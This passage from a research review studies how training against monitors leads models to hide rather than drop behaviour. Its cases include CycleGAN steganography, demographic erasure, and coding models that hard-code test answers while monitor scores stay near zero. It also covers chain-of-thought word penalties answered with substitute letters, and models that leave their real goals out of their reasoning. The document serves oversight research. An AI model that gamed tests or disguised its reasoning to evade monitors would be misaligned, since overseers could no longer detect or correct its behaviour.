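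These cases fit the conditional claim well. The hidden signal raised the loss less than a readable translation would have, so training favored it. This does practical damage because the recoverability requirement was meant to make the translation accurate, and a hidden copy of the input satisfies it however bad the visible translation is. In one of Bashkirova and colleagues' examples, the network labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet the reconstructed image still showed the car intact.

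If the whole map counts as one channel, this is masking in the same sense as in the other cases. The image passes as a map, but its pixels still carry the photograph's details.

### Blocking the signal

Since faint noise destroys the message, one remedy is to add noise to the map during training, before it reaches G, so that a faint code from F does little to help reconstruction. Bashkirova and colleagues tried this. They also tried adding a second discriminator, which receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and learns to pick out the original.

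To measure what remained, they replaced every pixel of the generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use. This removes faint variations and leaves the visible map almost unchanged. If G uses only the visible map, the reconstruction should get no worse, but its error rose by 21.8 for ordinary CycleGAN, by 12.3 after training with noise and by 7.5 with the extra discriminator. For video game scenes translated into pictures that mark each type of object with a colour, the increases were 27.4, 9.2 and 11.4 respectively.

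Both methods reduced the hiding substantially but didn't end it. With the extra discriminator, the model still reconstructed some road markings from pictures that didn't show them. The comparison is also partly confounded, because most of the treated models gave reconstruction less weight in the loss, which by itself weakens the training pressure to hide information. Only the noise-trained street-map model kept the original weight.

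The measure can also mislead because it is the difference between two errors, which can be small when the reconstruction was already poor. MUNIT, another translation method, scored just 2.5 on the game scenes, but it labelled them much less accurately than CycleGAN (12.6% against 22.6%).

Chu and colleagues hoped that a network prevented from hiding information would learn more meaningful translations. Accuracy on the game scenes rose only slightly, from 22.6% to about 24%, while a network trained on matching pairs reached 40.4%.

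Another approach is to clean the map before G reads it. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, put a denoising network between the two translators. Utz and colleagues compared this with added noise and with their own filter, which removes the finest half of the detail in an image. They judged by eye whether hidden information remained, then used the generated images to train a separate network to find nuclei in real ones. Its F1 score combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of nuclei it finds:

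| Treatment | Hidden information | F1, lenient matching | F1, strict matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | plainly present | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Filter | none seen | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Denoising network | reduced | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| Added noise | apparently removed | 50.3% | 44.5% |

These results are averages of three runs. The results with noise varied greatly between runs, probably because noise made training unstable. On a simpler set of images, there was less hiding to begin with, and the filter made little difference under lenient matching.

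The filter didn't make the first network draw all the nuclei. Some were still missing from the images, but they were now missing from the returned masks too, so the masks matched the images and the pairs were useful as training data. Blocking the hidden channel can therefore make a reconstruction match the visible image without making the translation complete. A filter for fine detail also can't block information hidden in coarser patterns, just as added noise can't obscure signals stronger than the noise.

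### A separate place for what the map leaves out

Chu and colleagues instead proposed adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels to hold the extra information. *Augmented CycleGAN* (2018) similarly pairs the translated image with a separate code that holds whatever the image can't show.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea for images containing things that have no counterpart in the other kind of image, such as place names on a map, which don't appear in an aerial photograph. When CycleGAN turns such a map into a photograph and back, it can keep the names only by hiding them in the photograph. StegoGAN learns to separate this information inside the first network and passes it directly to the second. It also adds faint noise to the photograph to discourage hiding information there.

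This makes relocation part of the design, like the side channels in concept models. It also shares their weakness, because the network could send everything along the direct path, so Wu and colleagues had to penalise its use. Without the penalty, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real maps rose from 77 to 271.

With the penalty, StegoGAN was good at avoiding invented content. Wu and colleagues trained it on brain scans in which only the target images included tumours, then tested it on healthy brains. CycleGAN drew false tumours on 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels, and StegoGAN on 1.1. People can also see roughly which parts of an image the direct path carries. On maps with place names, that path covered 81% of the lettering, but lettering made up only about a quarter of the area it covered.

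### The same round trip through text

Researchers now use this kind of training to explain language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a list of activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The reward depends on how accurately the second model rebuilds the activations, which it can do even if the description isn't readable or true.

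In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The Anthropic researchers then trained both models first on summaries written by Claude, the company's language model, and penalised drift in the describing model during later training. As a counterpart to the noise test, they checked for hidden codes by changing the wording of the descriptions but keeping the meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of steganography. They still think enough optimisation would probably produce it eventually.

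*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a replication on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that found a problem that rewording the descriptions may not reveal. The experimenters started one pair of models on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, that pair's descriptions scored 0.7% for accuracy about the text, but its rebuilt activations captured 68% of the variation in the originals. A pair that started on honest summaries captured 70%, and its descriptions scored only 7.6% for accuracy.

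This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A pair of models trained only on the paragraph about that word reached 67%. The experimenters also suggest that the false statements might vary with the text in a regular way that the second model learns to decode. A paraphrase would leave such a code intact, because it would still make the same false claims.

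## Training against a classifier that reads the network's activations

CycleGAN's discriminator wasn't trained to look for the hidden photograph. But researchers can train a classifier to find the information they want removed, then train the network until that classifier fails. Some have used this method to stop models from relying on attributes such as race and gender. The method aims to make information unreadable, so strictly speaking it isn't a legibility intervention, but its objective has the same form as training against a monitor for bad behaviour. In both cases, the loss falls when a classifier that reads the activations fails to detect its target, and developers would like to conclude that the target is absent.

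### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks on tweets. An *encoder* turned each tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier used the list to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A second classifier, the *adversary*, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same list. Training adjusted the adversary to lower its own loss, while it adjusted the encoder to minimise

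task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The encoder therefore did better when the adversary did worse. The tweets were split evenly between two demographic groups, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, and the adversary's accuracy settled at about that level.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the *attacker*, on its output. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, but it did better:

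| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without an adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the sentiment task, measured as the attacker's accuracy above the 50% expected by chance, but very little of the information about gender. Elazar and Goldberg found the gap between adversary and attacker surprising. It probably arose because the adversary had to learn from an encoder that kept changing in response to it, while the attacker learned from a fixed encoder.

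Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. With five adversaries at once, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task fell to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task. Setting λ to 5 also reduced the sentiment classifier's accuracy to chance. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed all the information.

To find out where the information about race was, Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of two encoders, one trained without an adversary and one trained with five. Each encoder had a table of word vectors and a recurrent network that read them in order. The attacker reached 67.8% accuracy with the recurrent network from the encoder trained without an adversary and the word vectors from the encoder trained with five. The opposite combination gave 59.3%, so most of the information came from how the network combined words.

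In another version, race helped predict sentiment, because 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one group and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. The attacker, trained and tested on balanced data, reached 60.6% accuracy after adversarial training, compared with 56.0% in the balanced version. This is what the conditional claim would predict, although the untreated encoder also held more information about race in this version (73.5%).

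A classifier's success at recovering an attribute doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested the gender and age attackers on text from other sources. Accuracy was mostly between 48% and 53%, with one clear exception of 55.1% for age in blogs. Attackers trained on the untreated encoder did no better on new text. The original attackers had apparently learned patterns peculiar to one collection of tweets, which could hardly bias the network's decisions on other text.

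Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which the original attacker had reached 59.7% on 166,000 new tweets from the same collection. They also say their result does not change the main 2018 finding that adversarial training doesn't always remove what it targets. Elazar and Goldberg advised against trusting the adversary's score and recommended checking it with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

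### Gender bias in word vectors

Sometimes the reading method is a projection onto a single direction. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by its projection onto the direction from "she" to "he", which is roughly how far the vector points that way. *Hard debiasing* sets this projection to zero for every word that isn't inherently gendered. *Gender-neutral GloVe* instead trains new vectors that concentrate gender information in their last number, which users can discard.

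Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that both methods left most of the bias in place. They had an algorithm sort the treated vectors of the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters, without giving it any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy after hard debiasing and 85.6% with gender-neutral GloVe, compared with 99.9% and 100% for the corresponding untreated vectors. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words and tested on 4,000 others was right 88.9% of the time after hard debiasing and 96.5% with gender-neutral GloVe, compared with 98.3% and 98.7% for the untreated vectors.

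The geometry explains why so much survived. If *g* is the gender direction, scaled to length one, removing it from the vectors *u* and *v* reduces the squared distance between them by

(u · g − v · g)²

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have projections of −0.30 and −0.28 on the gender direction. Removing that direction reduces their squared distance by only 0.0004, so they stay almost as close as before. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still surrounded by stereotypically female words. A program that screens job applications could learn a bias from those neighbours without using the gender direction.

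Hard debiasing is therefore a clear case of masking. It removes the quantity that researchers used to measure bias but leaves the relations between neutral words unchanged. Gender-neutral GloVe was designed to move gender information into one number in each word vector, which users would discard, but the other numbers evidently kept most of it.

### What linear erasure guarantees

A more general approach removes whatever any linear classifier could use. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. A better prediction here means a lower average loss, and the result holds for any convex loss, including the usual training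 losses.

One direction of the proof is short. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. Because the classifier is linear, the group's average score is the score of its average activations. If two groups have the same average activations, they therefore have the same average score, and the classifier can't do better than giving that score to every member of both groups.

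LEACE makes the smallest edit that equalises these averages. For a yes/no concept, let *d* be the difference between the two groups' averages, μ the overall average and Σ the matrix that records how the activations vary together. Assuming Σ is invertible, LEACE replaces the activations *x* with

x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

When the activations for two inputs differ by exactly *d*, their fractions differ by one, so the formula subtracts one more *d* from one than from the other and the activations become identical. The two averages become identical for the same reason.

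Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from the last layer of BERT, a language model, as it processed short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance. A classifier that predicted the person's profession was still right 77.3% of the time, compared with 79.3% before. The gap between how often it correctly classified men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158.

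Most of the gap returned even though no linear classifier could predict gender from these activations. This is possible because LEACE equalises averages over the whole population, while the gap is between people in the same profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this difference in medical images. A hospital might share a model's activations so that others can diagnose a collapsed lung, but want to conceal whether the patient has a chest tube.

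A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that 75% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of patients without one, and that after erasure a single activation remains:

| | No chest tube | Chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 | −1 |
| Collapsed lung | 2 | 1 |

The activation averages 0.5 both for patients with a tube (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1) and for patients without one (0.25 × 2). A linear classifier given only this activation can't improve on a constant guess, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can tell exactly who has a tube.

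Equalising the numbers within each row would prevent this, but then the activation would depend only on the diagnosis. Patients with a tube would have a higher average again, because more of them have a collapsed lung. He and colleagues prove that whenever the task and the attribute are associated, no edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and among cases with the same task label without also destroying the linear signal for the task. In tests on photographs of faces, such leakage remained after LEACE in all four image models they tried. Chest tubes also remained detectable among X-rays with the same diagnosis.

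They also warn that a fully trained linear probe must score exactly at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, because LEACE is designed to guarantee this. That score is therefore no evidence of how a probe would score on new data.

Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to every layer of a language model in turn, removing linear information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The loss of Meta's LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions had no visible effect. They suggest imposing such constraints during training, but leave open whether gradient descent would get around them by encoding the concept nonlinearly. The strong claim implies that training against a linear probe would have this result, but their experiments don't test it because they edited models that had already finished training.

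### Removal that holds against nonlinear classifiers

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. For example, if an activation is always 0 in one group and equally often −1 or 1 in the other, both groups average 0, and the best linear probe under the usual loss gives every input the same score. A classifier that squares the activation still separates the groups perfectly.

Protection against one nonlinear classifier may not extend to others. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed the gender information available through one *kernel*, a function that implicitly gives a linear classifier a particular set of nonlinear features. Classifiers with that kernel could no longer predict gender reasonably well, but other nonlinear classifiers could. Deleting whatever a probe uses can also remove useful information, because the probe may use features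 other than the concept's own. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found that a probe did this even in a setup designed to favour learning only the concept's features.

Later work suggests that an attribute can be removed almost completely from the activations. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of encoders to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the activations and the attribute. With a suitable kernel, this measure is zero only if the two are independent. In their main comparisons on BERT, the best earlier methods left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator brought them down to about chance.

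The drop in accuracy at predicting professions depended on the model. It was small when Akbari and colleagues used profession labels to guide the removal of gender from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's representations of biographies. They take this to mean that the drop reflects how a particular model has mixed the two kinds of information, and not necessarily a fact about professions and gender.

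Results on chest X-rays were less favourable. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tried to remove information about the patient's sex from models that detect fluid in the lungs. Adversarial training left an AUC of about 0.95 for predicting sex, where 0.5 is chance. They then compared other methods in a single exploratory training run for each setting:

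| Treatment | AUC for the diagnosis | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| LEACE on random nonlinear features | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 |
| Penalty on differences between the sexes' distributions | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
| Same output for every image | 0.500 | 0.502 |

With the random nonlinear features, linear probes performed close to chance, but nonlinear probes still recovered the information. Obliviator removed the information but substantially worsened diagnostic performance. The last row shows that a model can pass any test of removal by doing nothing. Parikh and colleagues caution that these figures don't establish general limits on the methods.

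They also question the goal of removing all information about sex. If the activations contain no such information, the model must predict the disease equally often in men and women. If 30% of men and 10% of women have the disease, the error rates for the two sexes must then add up to at least 20 percentage points, however good the model is. Some information about sex is also information about the disease, so removing all of it makes the diagnosis worse, an outcome the conditional claim allows for.

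### Three monitors for cheating

When the classifier is a monitor for cheating, the pressure is greater, because cheating can be the easiest way to earn the reward. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) used three such monitors while training a coding model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model received short Python problems, each with one visible test, and had to write out its reasoning and then a program. It earned the reward by passing the visible test, and the easiest way to cheat was to write a program that returned the answer the test expected. Zhou and Tao counted an answer as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

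The first monitor was a linear probe on one layer's activations. The other two cut the model's reasoning short instead of reading activations. They had a frozen copy of the model write a program immediately, then checked whether it matched the program the model eventually gave. A match suggests that the model had already settled on its program. One monitor did this at five points in the reasoning, and the other only at the one-quarter mark. The model needs no reasoning to write a program that returns a fixed answer, so an early match should be a sign of cheating. This sign is indirect because these monitors measure how early the model settles on a program, not whether it cheated.

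Before using the monitors in training, Zhou and Tao tested them on 256 answers from an earlier model, half of them cheating. The AUCs were 0.775 for the probe, 0.751 for the five-point monitor and 0.732 for the one-point monitor. A fourth monitor, a language model that rated how suspicious each answer looked, scored 0.505 and was dropped. The other three were decent detectors but far from perfect, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error for so few answers.

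Each monitor then took part in three training runs of 120 steps, which differed only in their random seeds. The monitor's score led to a penalty on the reward, and for the probe also to a term in the loss that acted directly on the activations. At the end of each run, Zhou and Tao collected 128 answers:

| Monitor in training | Monitor's score | Share of answers that cheated in each run |
|---|---|---|
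| Activation probe | about 0.000000001 during training | 95.3%, 96.9%, 96.1% |
| Five-point reasoning monitor | median 0 in every run | 15.6%, 93.8%, 88.3% |
| One-point reasoning monitor | median 0 in every run | 93.0%, 13.3%, 9.4% |

In a single run without a monitor, the model cheated in 98.4% of its answers, and its median score on the five-point measure was 1, the maximum. Every run with a reasoning monitor had a much lower median score, but only half of them had much less cheating. A developer who had only the median scores could not tell a run with 9% cheating from one with 94%.

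Average scores would have been no better. With the one-point monitor, the average was 0.020 in the run that cheated most and 0.127 and 0.154 in the other two, so choosing the run with the lowest average would have selected the worst model. The penalties in the training logs were also uninformative, because they were measured relative to other answers to the same problem, which removed the overall level of the score. Their averages fell in the same narrow range in every run, and only the hidden tests distinguished the runs.

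The runs with less cheating did not succeed either, because the model failed even the visible test in 42% to 56% of its answers. When it passed the visible test, it also passed the hidden tests 70% to 79% of the time, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs dominated by cheating. This suggests that the model approached the problems differently. The difference might not have lasted if training had continued past step 120, since one of the other runs switched to near-constant cheating only around step 96.

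It isn't clear that the monitors caused the difference. Of the ten runs, one had no monitor and six used a reasoning monitor. The three runs that avoided the changeover were all among those six, which would happen by chance one time in six if monitoring had no effect. Zhou and Tao don't claim that the monitors reduced cheating, or that one worked better than the other. Their claim requires only one example of each outcome at the same score, and they have three of each.

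In the three runs dominated by cheating, the score fell even though the model kept cheating, so these runs are best described as masking rather than removal. The hidden tests measured what the model did, whereas in the attribute experiments an attacker could find leftover information that the network may never have used.

### A probe that read the wrong token

The probe failed for a simpler reason. A probe that works on one token's activations may be useless on another's, and Zhou and Tao had validated theirs at the end of the program. During training, the code instead added a fixed exchange, in which the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully and the answer was "Yes", and then read the probe at the final token. The score there was about one billionth at every recorded step.

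Such a score has practically no influence on training, whether it is subtracted from the reward or used as a term in the loss. A billionth is too small to matter in the reward. In the loss, the effect depends on the slope of the probe's sigmoid output, which is q(1 − q) at an output *q*. When *q* is a billionth, the slope is also about a billionth, so gradient descent receives almost no signal about how to change the activations. The three runs were in effect training without a monitor, and they ended in the same way as the run that had none.

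The model did not cause this masking. The score was already at its floor when recording began, so training can't have pushed it there. These three models were cheating almost all the time, and when Zhou and Tao later applied the same probe at the right token, at the end of the program, its average scores for them were well above zero, between 0.58 and 0.68. In the original validation, cheating answers had averaged 0.80 and honest ones 0.46.

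A developer could easily mistake a flat line near zero for a monitor that is working perfectly. Running the validation answers through the training code would probably have exposed the error, because known cheating would also have scored close to zero. But even at the right token, the probe would not have separated the runs reliably. Its average score was higher for a model that cheated in 15.6% of its answers (0.54) than for one that cheated in 88.3% (0.25).

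The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a model trains against a working activation probe. Zhou and Tao report that, in earlier work, the result depended on the combination of detector strength, training pressure and the regularisation that keeps the model close to its starting point, with some models ending up honest and others obfuscated. All of Zhou and Tao's own runs used weak regularisation, where the earlier work had found cheating to be common.

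## Penalising words in a chain of thought

A monitor for a reasoning model can be as simple as a list of forbidden words. Developers may penalise these words in a chain of thought because users can see the reasoning and customers or regulators want it to look harmless. Developers who catch a model planning to fake a test result may also hope that penalising the plan will stop the model from faking the result.

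Penalising words in a chain of thought rewards a model for leaving them out, which it can do either by giving up the behaviour they describe or by no longer writing about it. OpenAI wrote in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026) that it had already shown that rewarding well-behaved reasoning can lead a model to omit incriminating thoughts while it still misbehaves.

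### Omitted, reworded or computed elsewhere

When a penalty removes words from a chain of thought but the behaviour persists, people often confuse three possible explanations. For example, a model might multiply 234 by 789 and write out steps such as "234 × 700 = 163,800".

Suppose a model is penalised for using certain words in its chain of thought while it multiplies two numbers. If it stops adding a remark about wanting to impress the user, it has *omitted* a thought. No computation has moved, because the multiplication never needed the remark. If it writes the same steps with a different multiplication sign, it has *reworded* them and still relies on the text to work out the answer. Both outcomes are masking, because only the monitor's count has changed. Relocation occurs only if the model stops writing the steps, gives just the answer, 184,626, and is right as often as before, because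 the computation has then moved from the text into the activations.

OpenAI's earlier result is a case of omission. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) point out that nobody showed the model had used the suppressed text for computation. Without that evidence, we can't tell whether any computation had to move elsewhere when the text disappeared.

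### What replaced the penalised words

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap by choosing tasks on which written reasoning helps a lot, then penalising the words that express that reasoning.

In their coin task, the model learns which side of a coin is up at the start and whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before. It must name the final side. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1. From this the researchers subtracted

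1 − exp(−0.075 × *n*)

where *n* is a weighted count of forbidden strings in the reasoning. They began with "Heads" and "Tails" and later added shorter forms, down to the initials.

With ten forbidden strings at full weight, the penalty is 0.53, so a model that reasons in plain words and is always right earns 0.47. Writing filler and guessing earns 0.55 on average, so the penalty makes reasoning in plain words less rewarding than not reasoning. The same reasoning in words that aren't forbidden earns the full 1.

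In the run that succeeded, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote "R" and "L" in place of the two sides. Other runs produced other pairs of letters. Only one of the three final runs succeeded, despite a lot of tuning, and training went faster when the researchers supplied examples of successful reasoning, so the hard part seems to have been finding a workable substitute.

They then tested whether the letters did any work, by starting the model's reasoning for it on 320 problems:

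| Start of the reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" with no letter | 98% |
| "Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "Flip 1: L" | 55% |

A fixed letter is wrong about half the time. Later flips are described only relative to earlier ones, so one wrong state makes the final answer wrong, and a model that always continued from the supplied letter would score about 50%. If the model did this on a share *p* of the problems and kept its usual 98% accuracy on the rest, it would score 98 − 48*p*, so the observed score puts *p* at roughly 0.89. The model was using the new letters to work out its answers, which makes this a clear case of rewording.

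The multiplication task gave a similar result, though the evidence is less direct. When the researchers penalised only the asterisk, the model wrote "times" instead. They extended the list twice, finally to about 70 terms, and each time the model switched to an expression that wasn't on it. The last was a character that looks almost exactly like an asterisk. They didn't report the insertion test for this task, but changing the model's method would probably have brought no benefit, since a different symbol was enough to avoid the penalty.

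### Names that nobody had penalised

For their third task, Skaf and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model stories in which characters move objects and tell each other things, and asked it who knows or believes what. They penalised the model for using the characters' names in its reasoning. Every 96 training steps, they tested it on stories with names that had never appeared in training.

The model also used fewer of the new names, and almost as soon as the penalties began, it started replacing them with nicknames, initials, general nouns or Chinese text. It had apparently learned to avoid names in general, so a monitor looking for a name that no one had ever penalised could miss it too.

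The prompt could influence which substitute the model used. In an early experiment, the prompt asked for the final answer in lower case. The model began to write names in lower case as well, which the string check didn't catch. The researchers removed the instruction from later prompts.

Some of the examples counted as encoding look more like confusion. In one, the model treats a name in the question as a typing error and reasons about a different character. In another, it raises the possibility that someone is called "Mixology". Task scores dipped when names almost vanished and recovered as substitutes spread, which suggests that the substitutes helped. But some of the questions need only a yes or no, and there was no insertion test. The spread to new names is well supported, but it is less certain that the model was still doing the same reasoning with them.

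The researchers also had to stop the model from producing empty reasoning. In the coin and multiplication tasks, a response of 30 tokens or fewer lost two points, more than a right answer could earn. In early work on the stories, adding the task score to the name penalty led the model to write random words that weren't names. The experiments therefore show what can happen when training penalises certain words and also discourages empty reasoning. They don't show how often ordinary training would produce rewording, and a developer who penalised words without these safeguards might just get less reasoning and worse answers.

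### Whether the reasoning was hidden

Skaf and colleagues call the result steganographic, meaning that the answer depends on reasoning the monitor can't detect. If the monitor only checks for words on a list, a single synonym is enough to meet this definition.

Schulz and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for reasoning about one topic in text that appears to be about another. They object that in the 2025 experiments the model learned to avoid the flagged words but its reasoning "stays legible". They class this as encoded reasoning, which may be hard to read but is not disguised as innocent text.

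The objection seems right, at least for the coins and the multiplication. Someone who saw a letter change whenever a flip came out different would soon work out what the letters stood for. Skaf and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger monitor may detect reasoning that a weaker one misses, and that a string check is much cruder than what a developer might use. Their experiment is good evidence against relying on word lists, but it provides only weak evidence about monitors that analyse meaning. The image translator's faint patterns fit the narrow definition better than these examples do.

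### When the reward ignores the text

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning on outputs alone has also changed chains of thought, an effect known as spillover.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models on the same prompts and rewarded only the final output. One model in each pair was rewarded for doing the task as stated, and the other for something the developer wouldn't want, such as exceeding the word limit in the prompt, favouring one company's model when judging two equally good responses, or writing code that passed some tests and failed others.

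Across three base models and these three tasks, the wrongly rewarded models showed the unwanted behaviour in 87% of test answers, compared with 5% for their counterparts. A language model that saw the prompt, the intended task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. Some answers reached three times the word limit while the reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code".

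The models left the real goal out of their reasoning even though nothing in the text was penalised. The prompt didn't mention the goal, and the models could pursue it without writing it down. The text could still affect an answer without revealing the reason for it. Yan and Hewitt gave the trained models' reasoning on the word-limit task to an untrained model, which also tended to exceed the limit because the reasoning listed so many topics to cover. On the judging task, the reasoning often ended with the biased score, which the untrained model copied.

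They then had a language model describe what the reward favoured, based on sample outputs and their rewards. In a second training run, they added that description to half the prompts when generating responses, but trained the model as if the description hadn't been there. The monitor now caught 85% of the unwanted answers. The models still gave such answers 79% of the time, so the treatment mostly changed what the models disclosed. On the judging task, the monitor also began to wrongly flag models that had learned the right goal.

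Rewarding only outputs can make reasoning more informative, too. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, rewarded two small models for accuracy and format. Monitorability usually rose early in training, especially on instruction-following data, then levelled off or declined. It didn't reliably track task performance. They attribute the gains mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the reasoning.

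### Penalties on length

Developers also often penalise length, because long reasoning is slow and expensive. Shorter reasoning might reveal less. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three incentives under the same training set-up: a fixed cap, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

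They measured faithfulness by how much a chain of thought helps other models predict its author's answers to similar questions. If *a* is the predictors' accuracy without the reasoning and *b* is their accuracy with it, the score is

(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

Going from 70% to 80%, for example, closes a third of the gap to perfect prediction. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In one model, a length target cut the reasoning by about 70% and lowered the score from 38.4% to around 21%.

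The score fell mainly because the models had become less consistent, so the drop is weak evidence that computation had become hidden. A model that answers the same question differently on different attempts is hard to predict, whatever reasoning it writes. Changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in the length of the reasoning (0.46). In another model, the reasoning became 65% shorter and the score rose slightly.

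Lewis-Lim and colleagues also checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a user's opinion or a misleading cue had changed the answer. The monitor mostly still could after the reasoning was shortened, except when the compression was very heavy. This may be because it takes only a sentence to state that a suggestion influenced the answer.

A length penalty sometimes destroys useful computation without moving it elsewhere. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.005 points of reward for every token. After 50 training steps, its average response to a set of school mathematics problems had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. These averages imply that the reward still rose, from 0.147 to 0.209, because the smaller penalty outweighed the lost accuracy. The model couldn't do all the work without the text,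 so its answers got worse, as the conditional claim predicts when no other channel is available.

### Rewarding disclosure

Training can also encourage disclosure. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts with and without an added influence, such as a suggested answer or pressure to underperform. They trained models to describe the influence in their reasoning, using three methods that all generally improved monitorability.

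They also found that the usual measure can overstate how much a monitor catches. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer on 20% of questions without the suggestion and on 40% with it. Out of 100 such answers given with the suggestion, perhaps 50 would have occurred anyway. If the monitor flags 60 of the 100, it may have caught all 50 that the suggestion caused, or only ten of them along with the 50 others. The usual measure gives the optimistic figure, 100%, but the true figure could be as low as 20%. On one task, training raised a model's score by 12 points on the optimistic measure and lowered it by 6 on the pessimistic one.

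In Yan and Hewitt's word-limit and judging tasks, the properly rewarded models never showed the unwanted behaviour, so the two figures are the same and this doubt doesn't arise.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward that favours reasoning that carries information about the model's own output, and that needs no monitor or labels. Monitorability improved in three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, including one trained against a monitor. Fu and colleagues caution that this kind of reward can also encourage information unrelated to the behaviour a monitor is meant to detect.

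### Reasoning that needs no text

The experiments with penalised words don't show computation moving out of the text. Comparisons between models of different sizes give better evidence that it could. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) compared a series of models, spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, at equal performance on mathematics, science and coding. A large model that reasoned briefly was generally harder to monitor than a smaller one that reasoned at length. A large model does more computation for each token, so it can do more without writing it down. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the sizes didn't fit the trend. The study also didn't track a single model as it was trained with a penalty, which would be necessary to show that computation had moved.

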